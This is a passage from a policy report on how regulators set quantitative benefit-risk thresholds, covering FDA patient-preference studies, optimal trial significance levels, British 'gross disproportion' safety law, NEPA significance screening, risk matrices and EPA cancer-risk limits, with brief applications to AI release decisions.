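The best-known regulatory use of this method concerns weight-loss devices. According to *Patient Preferences in Regulatory Benefit-Risk Assessments*, the FDA's center for medical devices sponsored the experiment, while its drug center took a more qualitative approach to patients' views. Ho (2016) recounts in *A Framework for Incorporating Patient Preferences Regarding Benefits and Risks* that public comments and a workshop had persuaded the agency that it needed a scientific way to study preferences.

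The survey asked 540 American adults with a body mass index (BMI) of 30 or more to choose between devices that differed in effectiveness, safety and other features. The researchers used the answers to build a tool that gives the smallest weight loss a patient would accept for a given set of risks, and the highest risk of death they would accept for a given weight loss. For example, a risk-tolerant patient would accept a 0.01 percent (1 in 10,000) risk of death to lose about 10 percent of body weight for five years. The tool also covers more cautious patients, who require more weight loss for the same risk.

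In January 2015 the FDA approved the Maestro system, an implant that controls hunger by sending electrical pulses to a nerve. The device had failed to meet the main goals of its pivotal trial, and the agency relied in part on the survey of how patients trade weight loss against risk, according to Medtech Insight's *FDA Weighs Patients' Risk Tolerance in Approving Obesity Device*. RTI International, which ran the survey with the FDA, describes this as the first time a patient preference study affected the approval of a new device. But RTI also concedes, in *Giving Patients a Voice in Regulatory Decisions*, that nobody can say how much weight the agency gave to the survey. The FDA combined the results with the rest of the evidence using judgment it did not explain.

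Few decisions followed this example at first. *Integrating the Voice of the Patient Into the Medical Device Regulatory Process* reports five completed device decisions that included preference data, and attributes the small number to uncertainty about how to design suitable studies and a lack of standards for choosing among methods.

Another difficulty is whose preferences to use. The survey included anyone with a BMI of 30 or more, but the FDA approved Maestro for a narrower group. BioCentury's *FDA uses patient preference data to approve obesity device* (2015) reports that patients needed a BMI of at least 40, or at least 35 with a related illness, and must have tried and failed to lose weight in a supervised programme. People in that position might accept more risk than the average participant. Experience of treatment can also affect how much risk people accept. In *Use of Bayesian decision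 analysis to maximize value*, Chaudhuri, Ben Chaouch and colleagues found that Parkinson's patients who had already had deep brain stimulation tolerated more risk in exchange for better results.

Some studies set weights without asking patients. *Quantitative Benefit–Risk Assessment of COVID-19 Vaccines Using the Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis* took its weights from 22 Korean professionals. Sixteen were physicians, out of 54 invited, and the other six worked for companies connected with the vaccines.

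A regulator can handle patients' differing preferences about a weight-loss implant fairly well. It can approve the device for people who want it, and cautious patients can decline. The person who accepts the risk of surgery is also the one who hopes to lose weight.

### Choosing a significance level

Regulators also weigh benefits against harms when they decide how much evidence to require. A drug trial can make a useless drug look effective by luck, or an effective drug look useless. The significance level is the highest chance of the first error that the trial's designers will accept. It is nearly always 2.5 percent in conventional trials that companies submit to FDA, according to the agency's draft guidance *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026), and the same figure applies whether the drug treats a rash or a fatal cancer.

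Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, propose choosing the level that causes the least expected harm to patients. They call their method Bayesian decision analysis because it assigns a probability in advance to the drug's being effective. With that probability set at one half, the expected harm is:

½ (N c₁ α + n c₁) + ½ (N c₂ β + n γ N c₂)

The first bracket covers an ineffective drug with side effects. N is the number of people with the disease, c₁ is the harm from side effects to each person who takes the drug, and α is the significance level, so N c₁ α is the expected harm from wrongly approving the drug. The n participants who take the drug during the trial suffer the side effects whatever the regulator decides. The second bracket covers an effective drug. Here c₂ is the harm to each patient who goes without it, and β is the chance that the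 trial misses the drug's effect. The last term is the harm from delay, since a larger trial keeps an effective drug from everyone for longer. The constant γ sets how much each additional participant adds to that harm.

The two researchers took their figures for harm from a 2010 study of disease in the United States. They measured a disease's severity, c₂, on a scale from 0 to 1 by adding its deaths to the years that patients lived with disability, weighted by how bad the disability was, and dividing by the number of people who had the disease or died of it. The equivalent calculation for the adverse effects of medical treatment gave a c₁ of 0.07, which they used for every drug. They then searched for the significance level and trial size with the lowest expected harm for each of 25 leading causes of death. These are some of the results:

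| Disease | Severity | Best significance level | Patients in each arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.86% | 1,027 |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 16.64% | 1,300 |
| Hypertensive heart disease | 0.27 | 8.06% | 1,633 |
| Alzheimer's disease | 0.18 | 5.05% | 1,845 |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 1.32% | 2,387 |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.22% | 2,414 |

For pancreatic cancer, wrongly rejecting a drug does about ten times as much harm per patient as wrongly approving one (0.71 against 0.07). For prostate cancer it does somewhat less. The effect on the best threshold is easy to see by holding the pancreatic cancer trial at 1,027 patients in each arm and comparing two significance levels under the same model:

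| | Level of 2.5% | Level of 27.9% |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of approving an ineffective drug | 2.5% | 27.9% |
| Multiplied by harm of 0.07 | 0.002 | 0.020 |
| Chance of rejecting an effective drug | 19.1% | 1.2% |
| Multiplied by harm of 0.71 | 0.136 | 0.009 |
| Average of the two harms | 0.069 | 0.014 |

The looser level lets through about eleven times as many ineffective drugs and still reduces the expected harm from wrong decisions by four-fifths.

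The direction of this result is more reliable than the exact percentages. Later calculations for cancer trials put the best level for brain cancer at about 48 percent, assuming a 65 percent chance that a drug was ineffective. Raising that chance to 80 percent cut the best level to 19 percent, which is still far above 2.5 percent. Using a single value of 0.07 for side effects is also a weakness, because some cancer drugs are much more toxic than others. Very loose levels could also encourage companies to develop drugs that barely work. One proposed remedy is a temporary approval that expires unless further data confirm the benefit.

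Montazerhodjat and Lo have a strong reply to the charge that their figures are arbitrary. They ran the model in reverse to find the disease for which the conventional threshold of 2.5 percent would be best. In a trial with a 90 percent chance of detecting an effective drug, that disease would affect about 17,500 people and have a severity of 0.02, milder than any of the 25 diseases they studied. A regulator that applies 2.5 percent to every disease is therefore also using weights, and would have trouble defending them for pancreatic cancer.

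Researchers have since combined the method with preference surveys, so that patients' answers help set the weight given to each error. *Use of Bayesian decision analysis in the design of patient-centered clinical trials* (Ben Chaouch, Xu and colleagues, 2025) applies this approach to devices for kidney failure.

The FDA's 2026 draft allows companies to propose success criteria that minimize expected "loss", including losses from wrong approval, wrong rejection and safety problems. The passage on this is short and has no worked example. Witold (2026), in *FDA guidance on Bayesian clinical trials*, a post on a statistics blog, welcomes the passage but doubts that anyone could build a trial from it. Viele (2026), in *Guide to the Draft FDA Bayesian Guidance 2026*, a commentary from a statistical consultancy, considers it hard to get the parties to agree on the starting probabilities and on values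 for the benefits and risks, but considers the analysis easy once they have. Viele adds that the FDA will need to treat rival companies alike when its experts hold different beliefs, and to honor its agreements when reviewers change.

### Gross disproportion in British safety law

British safety law contains an older attempt to define how far one side of a balance must exceed the other. Employers must reduce risks as far as is "reasonably practicable". The Court of Appeal interpreted that phrase in *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), a case about a miner who died when part of an underground roadway collapsed. Lord Justice Asquith held that the mine's owner had to make "a computation", weighing the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it. The owner could leave out a precaution only by showing "a gross disproportion between them", according to the judgment as quoted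 by the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator.

The test favours safety because the employer has to prove its case and must take a precaution even if it costs somewhat more than it is worth. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* gives two extreme examples. Spending £1 million to spare five workers bruised knees is obviously grossly disproportionate, while spending the same amount to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people is obviously proportionate. For cases in between, HSE (2025) acknowledges that its guidelines do not define "gross".

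Inspectors can still use a number. In HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist*, an employer may treat a precaution as not worth taking if:

cost ÷ benefit > disproportion factor

The factor starts just above 1 and rises with the risk. HSE gives the example of a chemical plant with 25 years left to run and a 1-in-100,000 chance each year of an explosion. To find the benefit of removing that risk, it multiplies the number of casualties by a money value for each, the annual chance of an explosion, and the 25 years. The money values date from 2003.

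| Casualties | Number | Value of preventing each | Expected benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 20 | £1,336,800 | £6,684 |
| Permanent injuries | 40 | £207,200 | £2,072 |
| Serious injuries | 100 | £20,500 | £512 |
| Slight injuries | 200 | £300 | £15 |
| Total | | | £9,283 |

HSE thinks a factor above 10 is unlikely here, so the company might have to spend up to about £93,000. If a blast wall that removed the risk cost £60,000, the cost would be 6.5 times the benefit and the company would have to build it, even though it would fail a simple cost-benefit test. If the wall cost £120,000, the cost would be 12.9 times the benefit and the company could apparently refuse.

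HSE warns, though, that estimates in these calculations can be wrong by a factor of three or more, and that a company which clears the threshold by less than that has not made a compelling argument. If the true chance of an explosion were 3 in 100,000, the benefit would be about £27,850 and the £120,000 wall would have a ratio of only 4.3. HSE also does not accept a calculation on its own, and a company cannot use one to avoid a statutory duty or to justify a risk that is intolerable in itself. Ruling out intolerable risks requires a separate limit.

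One objection to the money values is that some harms have no common scale. In HSE's table, one death is worth 4,456 slight injuries, and a death from cancer counts double. Many people would deny that any number of cuts and bruises adds up to a death. The practical defence of a published table is that it applies to every employer and critics can see exactly which figure to dispute. The objection also has little effect on the result here, since all 200 slight injuries contribute only £15.

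Reviewers can apply a disproportion factor to an AI release by treating the decision to withhold the model as the precaution. Withholding it deprives people of its benefits but spares them its harms. "Benefits substantially outweigh risks" then means that benefits divided by harms must exceed some factor, say 3. In the earlier hypothetical case, the second reviewer's 60 break-ins against 50 give a ratio of 1.2, so the model fails. The first reviewer's 60 against 10 give 6, so it passes. With the rival's product taken out of both sides, 12 against 10 give 1.2, and the model fails again. Setting a factor settles what "substantially" means, but the reviewers still have to agree on a baseline.

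Unlike this version, Britain's HSE counts only costs that fall on the employer, not costs to the public. An AI company arguing for release would probably rely mainly on benefits to the public, which HSE's rule would leave out.

### Inputs missing from an AI release decision

An AI company would lack several of the inputs it needs to replace a verbal judgment, such as Anthropic's on whether benefits justify the remaining risk, with one of these calculations.

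The scores in a multi-criteria decision analysis (MCDA) of a drug come from trials with a comparison group. An AI company can test whether a model helps novices with a laboratory task, but it cannot run a controlled trial to measure whether releasing the model leads to more attacks. Scales are also harder to set for AI. The share of patients with serious infections ranges from 0 to 100 percent, but "help with biological weapons" has no obvious worst result, and the swing weights depend on which result the analysts choose as the worst.

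HSE's calculation needs the annual probability of an explosion. Nobody has a comparable record from which to estimate the probability of a catastrophe caused by an AI model. If experts' estimates of the annual probability range from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000, the expected harm varies a hundredfold, and even a disproportion factor of 10 would not cover the uncertainty. Bayesian decision analysis also needs a starting probability. For cancer drugs, researchers can estimate it from the share of earlier drugs that worked. AI developers have released far fewer frontier models, and success with the last one may be weak evidence about a more capable successor.

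A company could use published values for deaths and economic losses, but none exist for a lasting loss of privacy or for a model that undermines human control over other AI systems. The company could invent values for these harms, but readers would have no outside figures to compare them with.

**Preferences of the people at risk.** A company could ask the public how much risk they would accept in return for better software or faster medical research. The survey would be informative, but it could not serve the same purpose as the obesity study, because cautious patients can refuse an implant but a hospital cannot opt out of attacks by someone using the model.

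A company can calculate a flipping point without most of these inputs. Suppose, for simplicity, that all 60 prevented break-ins would have hit large firms and all 50 new ones would hit small hospitals. The harm then exceeds the benefit if a hospital break-in is more than 1.2 times as bad as a break-in at a large firm. The company can publish that figure without knowing the true ratio, and anyone who thinks a hospital break-in is twice as bad can conclude that the harms outweigh the benefits.

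## Screening for significant effects in environmental review

US federal agencies make over 100,000 decisions a year that could affect the environment. Weighing benefits against harms takes time and data, so agencies need a quick way to pick out the few decisions that deserve close study. The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires that study when a project would have "significant" effects on the environment.

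### The levels of review

For each of the "major Federal actions" that NEPA covers, agency staff start with the quickest check, which is whether the project belongs to a category, such as routine maintenance, that the agency has already found to be normally harmless. If so, it qualifies for a categorical exclusion, and the agency can usually approve it without further analysis. If no exclusion applies, and the effects are unlikely to be significant or their significance is unknown, staff write an environmental assessment. The agency then either issues a finding of no significant impact, which ends the review, or prepares an environmental impact statement, which is the full study. If significant effects are foreseeable from the start, the agency can skip the assessment and go straight to the impact statement.

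| Level | Share of reviews | Number per year | Usual time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Categorical exclusion | About 95% | About 100,000 | A few days |
| Environmental assessment | Under 5% | Over 10,000 | 1 to 18 months, by agency average |
| Environmental impact statement | Under 1% | About 176 | 3.5 years (median, 2010–2018) |

The shares are an estimate by the Council on Environmental Quality (CEQ), the White House office that oversees NEPA, as reported by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The numbers and times come from CEQ's *Regulatory Impact Analysis for the Final Rule* (2020). The two sources do not quite agree, as the yearly numbers work out to about 91 percent exclusions and 9 percent assessments. Agencies do not routinely count exclusions or assessments, so the true split is uncertain. Impact statements have since become faster, with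 a median of 2.4 years for those completed between 2021 and 2024, according to the White House's *New Data Shows Biden-Harris Administration Improved Speed of Federal Permitting* (2025).

More recent data on energy projects show a similar pattern. Zapatka and Landau (2026), in *NEPA by the Numbers*, analysed about 32,000 reviews and found that 91 percent were exclusions. The share was 96 percent at the Department of Energy and 87 percent at the Bureau of Land Management. Larger solar projects were more likely than smaller ones to get a closer review.

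Exclusions tend to cover small projects, so counting decisions exaggerates how much activity is not studied. The US Forest Service approved 3,018 projects to thin or burn vegetation from 2003 to 2005. According to GAO's *Forest Service* (2006), about 72 percent used exclusions, but the other 28 percent covered 3.4 million of the 6.3 million acres.

### Categorical exclusions

To create an exclusion, an agency compiles a record showing that a category of actions "normally" has no significant effect. CEQ's current guidance, *Establishing, Revising, Adopting, and Applying Categorical Exclusions* (2026), interprets "normally" as "considerably more often than not". The evidence can be past assessments that all ended in findings of no significant impact, another agency's exclusion for similar work, or staff experience. Agencies have more than 2,000 exclusions, many with a numerical limit such as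 "less than one mile in length".

"Considerably more often than not" allows many exceptions. If 80 of every 100 projects in a category were harmless, the category would arguably qualify, and staff would have to catch the other 20 individually. They do this by looking for extraordinary circumstances, such as an endangered bird nesting beside a road that needs repair. Under the 2026 guidance, staff can still apply the exclusion despite the nest if they conclude that significant harm is unlikely, or if they change the project to avoid the harm, for example by moving the work to winter.

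Exclusions can also become outdated. Before the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico in 2010, the federal offshore drilling regulator had approved its well under an old exclusion. Legal Planet's *CEQ finalizes guidance for categorical exclusions* (2010) reports that CEQ responded by encouraging agencies to re-examine their exclusions at least every seven years. CEQ rescinded that guidance in April 2026. The replacement lets an agency that has borrowed another agency's exclusion keep using it after the original agency drops it, provided the reasons for the exclusion still hold.

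### Context and intensity

For projects without an exclusion, staff have to decide what "significantly" means in each case. From 1978 to 2020, CEQ's regulations required them to consider context and intensity. Context is the setting. Felling 50 acres of trees may matter a great deal to one valley but hardly at all to the country, and under the regulations the significance of a project at a single site usually depended on its local effects. Intensity is the severity of the effects, which officials judged using ten factors.

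The regulations did not assign weights to the factors or specify how many had to be present. They did settle two questions that the word "significantly" alone leaves open. An effect could be significant even if the agency believed it was beneficial on balance, so staff could not avoid a full study by arguing that the project was worth it. Uncertainty also counted towards significance, so missing evidence favoured more review.

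A dispute over cruise ships in Alaska shows how the factors worked. In 1996 the National Park Service decided to raise the summer limit on cruise ship visits to Glacier Bay from 107 to 139, with a possible later increase to 184. It wrote an environmental assessment and issued a finding of no significant impact. A conservation group sued, and in 2001 a federal appeals court ruled against the Park Service in *National Parks & Conservation Association v. Babbitt*. The table compares the main facts of the case with the ten factors, which FDA's *Guidance for Industry* (2006) reprints in full.

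| Factor | Glacier Bay |
|---|---|
| 1. Benefits as well as harms | More visitors would see the glaciers, but this could not cancel the harm |
| 2. Public health or safety | Little bearing on the ruling |
| 3. Unique characteristics of the area | A national park and a World Heritage Site |
| 4. Controversy over the effects | About 450 public comments, 85% of them opposed, some disputing the agency's evidence |
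| 5. Uncertain or unknown risks | The Park Service described the size of several effects on wildlife as unknown |
| 6. Precedent for future actions | The plan already provided for a second increase |
| 7. Cumulative effects | Each ship would add noise and disturbance to those from existing traffic |
| 8. Historic, cultural or scientific resources | Little bearing on the ruling |
| 9. Endangered or threatened species | Humpback whales and Steller sea lions, though the federal fisheries agency thought the plan unlikely to jeopardize either species |
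| 10. Possible violation of other laws | Little bearing on the ruling |

The judges relied mainly on uncertainty and controversy. The Park Service had argued that it would study the effects on wildlife once the extra ships were running, but the judges thought the point of the review was to find out those effects before deciding. They treated the controversy as relevant because critics had raised serious doubts about the agency's evidence, and opposition alone would not have been enough.

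The Park Service and the judges applied the same ten factors to the same record and reached opposite conclusions, so the list did not make the result predictable. But it made the disagreement easy to locate, because the Park Service had written that it did not know how badly the ships would disturb the animals, and anyone could compare that admission with factor 5.

After seven years of dispute over the trigger, the Park Service completed a full impact statement in 2003. It again set the limit at 139, its original choice, with room for later increases. This time it had a study to support the number.

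### Mitigated findings

An agency can also make a mitigated finding, which is a finding of no significant impact because it expects precautions to reduce the harm. It then applies the threshold to the residual risk, the risk that remains after the precautions. Suppose a company wants to lay a pipeline across a river where salmon spawn in autumn. Digging in October would do significant harm, but if the company agrees to dig only in July, the agency can issue a finding of no significant impact and skip the impact statement.

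Mitigated findings give companies a strong incentive to take precautions, since changing a schedule may save them years of review. But the agency may accept measures that do not work. At Glacier Bay, the Park Service relied partly on limits on ships' speed and routes, pollution controls, and further research. The court found almost no evidence that these measures would reduce the harm enough, and research done after the harm has occurred does not reduce it.

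NEPA has no penalty for failing to carry out a promised measure, so the consequences depend largely on where the agency recorded it. If the permit for the pipeline allows digging only in July, the agency can enforce that condition and may be able to suspend the permit, but a promise that appears only in the assessment is much harder to enforce. In 2011 CEQ advised agencies to consider further review when a measure had failed or nobody had carried it out, as long as the agency still had a decision to make about the project. Once the pipe is in the ground and the last permit is signed, the agency may have no decision left to make, in which case the approval stands even though the finding behind it was wrong.

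Mitigated findings can also lead to new exclusions. If an agency has repeatedly found that river crossings dug in July do no significant harm, it can use those findings to exclude such crossings from assessment. CEQ advises writing the July limit into the exclusion itself. This is safer than a promise in an assessment, because a company that digs in October does not qualify for the exclusion.

### The rules since 2023

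The 1978 factors are no longer binding. In 2020, CEQ replaced them with a shorter test based on the affected environment and the degree of the effects. CEQ's *Bipartisan Permitting Reform Implementation Rule* (2024) restored context and intensity, but it lasted less than a year.

Congress had meanwhile amended NEPA in the Fiscal Responsibility Act of 2023. It wrote the levels of review into the statute and required an impact statement only where a significant effect is "reasonably foreseeable". It gave agencies one year to finish an assessment and two years to finish an impact statement, or three if the project is extraordinarily complex. It also set page limits. Zapatka and Landau found that 83 percent of later energy assessments met their 75-page limit, while 35 percent of impact statements still exceeded 300 pages.

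Congress left "significant" undefined but changed what agencies must do about missing evidence. When choosing a level of review, an agency may now use any reliable data source. It need not commission new research unless the research is essential to a reasoned choice and the cost and delay are reasonable. An agency in the Park Service's position would have a better argument today for going ahead without knowing how the whales would react.

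CEQ withdrew the central regulations soon afterwards. In 2024 a federal appeals court held in *Marin Audubon Society v. FAA* that CEQ had no authority to issue binding NEPA rules, and in January 2025 President Trump ordered CEQ to rescind its rules, as Venable's *CEQ Formally Rescinds Its NEPA Implementing Regulations* (2026) recounts. The withdrawal took effect on April 11, 2025, and CEQ made it final in January 2026.

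Each agency now works from the statute and its own procedures. Seven agencies, including the Departments of Energy, Defense and Transportation, published new rules in July 2025, according to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *Agencies Significantly Narrowed NEPA Requirements, Changes Effective Immediately*. Several of the new procedures return to the 2020 test of affected environment and degree. E&E News' *Interior claws back NEPA regs* reports that the Department of the Interior has rescinded more than 80 percent of its NEPA regulations and moved most of them into a handbook. Handbooks are easier to revise than regulations. The law firm WilmerHale's commentary *Department of the Interior Finalizes NEPA Procedures* (2026) warns that practice may vary between bureaus and change over time.

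Agencies must rewrite these procedures again by June 1, 2027, under the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which the president signed on December 3, 2026 (Joule Post, *BAAJA Permitting Reform Becomes Law and Cuts NEPA Lawsuits to 150 Days*, 2026). *BAAJA and NEPA* (Johansson, 2026) describes how the Senate's version, which the House later passed unchanged, narrows the definition of a major federal action and adds exclusions, including one for certain infrastructure repairs costing less than $10 million. *What NEPA reform could mean for habitat review* (Waters, 2026) explains that the bill as introduced also directed agencies to leave out effects that are speculative or separated from the project by time or place. That would make it harder to count cumulative effects, the seventh of the old factors.

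The act also limits the consequences when an agency misjudges significance. Opponents must sue within 150 days, and a court that finds a flaw can only send the review back for correction while the project proceeds. Under such a rule, the extra cruise ships could have kept entering Glacier Bay while the Park Service redid its review. Courts had already begun to defer more to agencies on these questions.

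The phrase "significantly affecting" has stayed in the statute since 1969. Over the past six years, agencies have applied it under the 1978 factors, the 2020 test, the 2024 revision and now their own procedures. A company that relied only on the act's wording would have missed these changes.

### Significance matrices

The European Union's directive on environmental impact assessment, and the British rules derived from it, also make a full study depend on whether a project is likely to have "significant effects". In that study, consultants commonly rate each effect with a matrix. They judge how sensitive the affected place, species or group of people is, then how large the change would be, and read the significance from the cell where the two ratings meet.

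The Design Manual for Roads and Bridges, which British road authorities use, contains a typical example in its standard *LA 104*. This is the central part:

| Sensitivity | Minor change | Moderate change | Major change |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Slight or moderate | Moderate or large | Large or very large |
| Medium | Slight | Moderate | Moderate or large |
| Low | Neutral or slight | Slight | Slight or moderate |

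Effects rated moderate or higher usually count as significant. If a new road would slightly change the noise at a school, the consultant might rate the school as highly sensitive and the change as minor. The combined rating is then "slight or moderate", so the effect may or may not be significant. The manual requires the consultant to choose one of the two and support the choice with evidence.

Assessors using a matrix must rate sensitivity and size of change separately, so a critic can accept that the school is sensitive but dispute the size of the change. The matrix also makes ratings easier to compare across a long report on noise, water and wildlife. But most of the judgment is now in choosing the row and column. A consultant working for the developer could rate the school's sensitivity as medium, and the effect would fall to "slight" under the same matrix.

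Evidence from a related tool, the risk matrix, suggests that such choices vary a great deal. It has the same layout, with the probability of a harm on one side and its severity on the other. In *Further Thoughts on the Utility of Risk Matrices*, Ball and Watt (2013) had people use one to rate hazards in public leisure activities. Different assessors gave the same hazard vastly different ratings, and the ratings remained widely scattered even after the assessors had time to reflect and learn. Much of the variation came from their beliefs and general outlook, which a completed matrix does not record. Specialists rating effects in their own field might agree more often, particularly where a manual defines each category.

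### Cox's critique of risk matrices

A second problem is mathematical and would remain even if assessors agreed perfectly. *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) showed that a matrix can give a higher rating to the smaller of two risks.

In a simple example matrix, probability and severity both run from 0 to 1, and anything above 0.5 counts as high. A hazard that is high on both scales is rated "high", one that is high on only one scale is rated "medium", and the rest are rated "low". The actual risk is probability multiplied by severity.

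| Hazard | Probability | Severity | Actual risk | Matrix rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.065 | Medium |
| B | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.140 | Low |
| C | 0.10 | 0.65 | 0.065 | Medium |

Hazard B has more than twice the risk of either Hazard A or Hazard C but gets the lowest rating. An agency that reviewed only hazards rated medium or above would study A and C and miss B.

In this example, the probability and severity of each hazard add up to 0.75. Every hazard rated low therefore has a risk above 0.125, and every hazard rated medium has a risk below it. The matrix gets every comparison between the two groups wrong, while a coin toss would get half of them right. Cox calls matrices "worse than useless" in such cases. These cases arise when probability and severity are negatively correlated, so that likelier harms are milder. Many real hazards roughly follow this pattern, since small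 accidents are common and disasters are rare. They seldom fall on an exact line, though, so a real matrix would usually make fewer errors than this one.

Matrices can also give very different risks the same rating. In the same example, a hazard with a probability and severity of 0.51 has a risk of 0.26, and one with 0.99 for both has a risk of 0.98, but both are rated high. Cox found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small share of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, perhaps fewer than 10 percent.

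Significance matrices lose detail just as risk matrices do. The proof that risk matrices produce wrong rankings does not apply to them directly, because it relies on probability times severity being a meaningful quantity. Nobody has defined the product of a school's sensitivity and an increase in noise, so there is no true figure to compare the matrix's rating with. Where assessors of risk have numbers for probability and severity, they can easily multiply them instead of using a matrix. If they have only rough impressions, they can at least avoid treating the rating as a measurement.

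### Errors and avoidance

Two lessons from environmental review apply to any trigger, including the capability thresholds in AI safety frameworks.

**A quick test decides most cases.** For the great majority of projects, the decision that matters under NEPA is the choice of an exclusion, which takes a few days. Public debate concentrates on impact statements instead. If agencies wrongly excluded 1 percent of 100,000 projects a year, 1,000 projects with significant effects would go unstudied annually, more than five times the number of impact statements agencies complete. Nobody knows the real error rate, and it is hard to estimate because agencies do not routinely count their exclusions. Zapatka and Landau recommend that all agencies publish them. An auditor could then check what happened in a random sample of excluded projects, which would probably reveal more than another close reading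 of a few long impact statements.

**Applicants design projects to stay under the threshold.** In England, local authorities must consider whether a housing scheme needs a full environmental study if it has more than 150 homes or covers more than 5 hectares. A builder planning 155 homes therefore has a reason to drop five. Some of these changes are desirable, as when a pipeline company avoids an impact statement by moving its digging to July, which also protects the salmon. But a builder who splits 300 homes into two applications for 150 reduces the paperwork without reducing the harm. The 1978 regulations barred agencies from avoiding a finding of significance by breaking a project into small parts.

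Avoidance of review is often hard to prove. About 95 percent of US solar capacity is on private land, where most projects need no federal decision and so no NEPA review, but developers have many other reasons to choose private land.

Ireland required assessment of peat extraction only on sites of 50 hectares or more. By the time the European Court of Justice ruled against the country in 1999, no peat project had ever been assessed, even though many smaller operations were steadily stripping the bogs by machine. The court held that a government could not set the threshold by size alone, without considering the sites' locations and combined effects.

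## Setting a numerical limit on acceptable risk

Ireland's 50-hectare threshold for peat extraction was based on the size of a site, which was only a rough guide to the harm. Regulators of toxic chemicals have tried to set a numerical limit on the risk itself, usually a person's chance of getting cancer. The US laws they apply mostly state the limit in words, such as "unreasonable risk" or "ample margin of safety", so courts and agencies have supplied most of the numbers.

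### The benzene decision

Benzene is an industrial solvent that causes leukemia. In 1978 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) cut the legal limit for benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million (ppm) to 1 ppm. OSHA did not estimate how many deaths this would prevent. Its policy was to assume that no level of a carcinogen is safe unless someone proves otherwise, and to set the limit as low as feasible.

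The U.S. Supreme Court struck down the new limit in *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980). In the lead opinion, four of the nine justices held that OSHA may regulate only a "significant" risk. The agency had to show that workers exposed to 10 ppm more likely than not faced such a risk.

The opinion gives two examples. A one-in-a-billion chance of dying of cancer from a drink of chlorinated water is clearly not significant, while a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying from regularly inhaling petrol vapour might well be. The justices left OSHA to choose a point between these risks, which differ by a factor of a million, and added that the requirement "is not a mathematical straitjacket". OSHA nevertheless came to use the one-in-a-thousand example as a working rule, treating that level of risk over a 45-year working life as clearly significant.

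OSHA could have made a case from industry testimony that it rejected. Witnesses had testified that exposure under the old limit would cause at most two deaths every six years among about 30,000 workers. Over 45 years, that is at most 15 deaths, or 1 for every 2,000 workers, which is half the risk in the court's second example.

Better estimates were hard to get. One study had found seven leukemia deaths among 748 workers, where about 1.4 would have been expected. But some of those workers had probably breathed air with 100 ppm of benzene or more, so nobody could infer the risk at 10 ppm directly from the study.

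Government scientists had first proposed the 1 ppm limit for another chemical, vinyl chloride, because simple instruments could not detect much less. They thought it suited benzene because ordinary air in some places already contained up to 0.5 ppm. So this limit did not come from a risk estimate either. In 1987 OSHA adopted 1 ppm again, this time with estimates of the deaths it would prevent. The court's decision had delayed the limit by nine years and improved the reasons for it.

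### The vinyl chloride ruling

The Clean Air Act required the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to limit hazardous air pollutants with "an ample margin of safety to protect the public health". For vinyl chloride, EPA set the limit at whatever the best available technology could achieve, and would go lower only if the cost was not grossly disproportionate to the benefit. EPA's lawyer conceded in court that this approach would allow the agency to set a limit of 99 ppm for a pollutant known to cause harm at 100 ppm.

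In *Natural Resources Defense Council Inc v. US Environmental Protection Agency* (1987), the D.C. Circuit rejected that method. The judges held that EPA must first decide what level is "safe" by considering health alone. "Safe" did not mean free of risk, and the agency had to judge which risks are acceptable "in the world in which we live". EPA could consider cost and technology only afterwards, when it added the margin of safety, and it could then tighten the limit but not loosen it. The health-only step therefore sets a ceiling threshold, and EPA can balance health against cost and technology only below it.

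The judges did not choose a number, and they were wary of the usual way of deriving one. Scientists often estimate the risk from low exposures by drawing a straight line down from the high exposures they have studied. The court observed that the arithmetic of this method produces a risk above zero for any exposure, however small, even if no one has found harm at that level. It considered this uncertainty a reason for a margin of safety.

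### The two-step benzene rule

Marchant and Danzeisen (1989) report in *"Acceptable" Risk for Hazardous Air Pollutants* that EPA responded by trying to define "acceptable" risk explicitly for the first time. EPA proposed four approaches. One was to judge each case on all the evidence, and the other three each used a single limit: one expected cancer case a year, a 1-in-10,000 risk for the most exposed person, or a 1-in-1-million risk for that person.

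EPA's *National Emission Standards for Hazardous Air Pollutants* (1989), usually called the benzene rule, combines them in two steps:

1. **Acceptable risk.** EPA estimates the cancer risk to someone who breathes the highest concentration near a plant 24 hours a day for 70 years. It presumes that a risk of up to about 1 in 10,000 is acceptable, then checks this against other evidence, such as the number of people exposed and the quality of the data. It does not consider cost.
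2. **Ample margin of safety.** EPA then tries to bring as many people as possible to a risk of 1 in 1 million or less. Here it does consider cost and feasibility.

To justify a limit of 1 in 10,000, EPA compared it with a survey of everyday and industrial risks. These ranged from 1 in 10 to 1 in 10 million over a lifetime, so the survey could have supported nearly any limit. EPA's better argument was that many of its earlier decisions had held individual risks to about 1 in 10,000.

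The agency applied the two steps to four sources of benzene.

| Source | Highest individual risk | Expected cancer cases | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethylbenzene and styrene plants | 2 in 100,000 | 1 every 300 years | No new controls |
| Storage tanks | Up to 4 in 10,000, cut to 3 in 100,000 | 1 every 10 to 20 years, cut to 1 every 25 | New controls |
| Coke by-product plants | 7 in 1,000, cut to 2 in 10,000 | About 2 a year, cut to 1 every 20 years | New controls |
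| Equipment leaks | 6 in 10,000 | 1 every 5 years | No new controls |

Two of the final estimates were above 1 in 10,000. EPA accepted the coke plants because it thought their emissions were probably overstated. It gave the same reason for equipment leaks and believed the true risk was close to the limit, but had no better estimate to prove it. An outsider can see from the record that EPA departed from its limit and why, but could not have predicted from the limit alone that EPA would accept a risk of 6 in 10,000.

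EPA considered cost in the second step when it declined to require stricter controls on the storage tanks. The controls would have cost about $1.3 million a year and prevented one cancer case every 100 years, or $130 million per case.

### From exposure to expected cases

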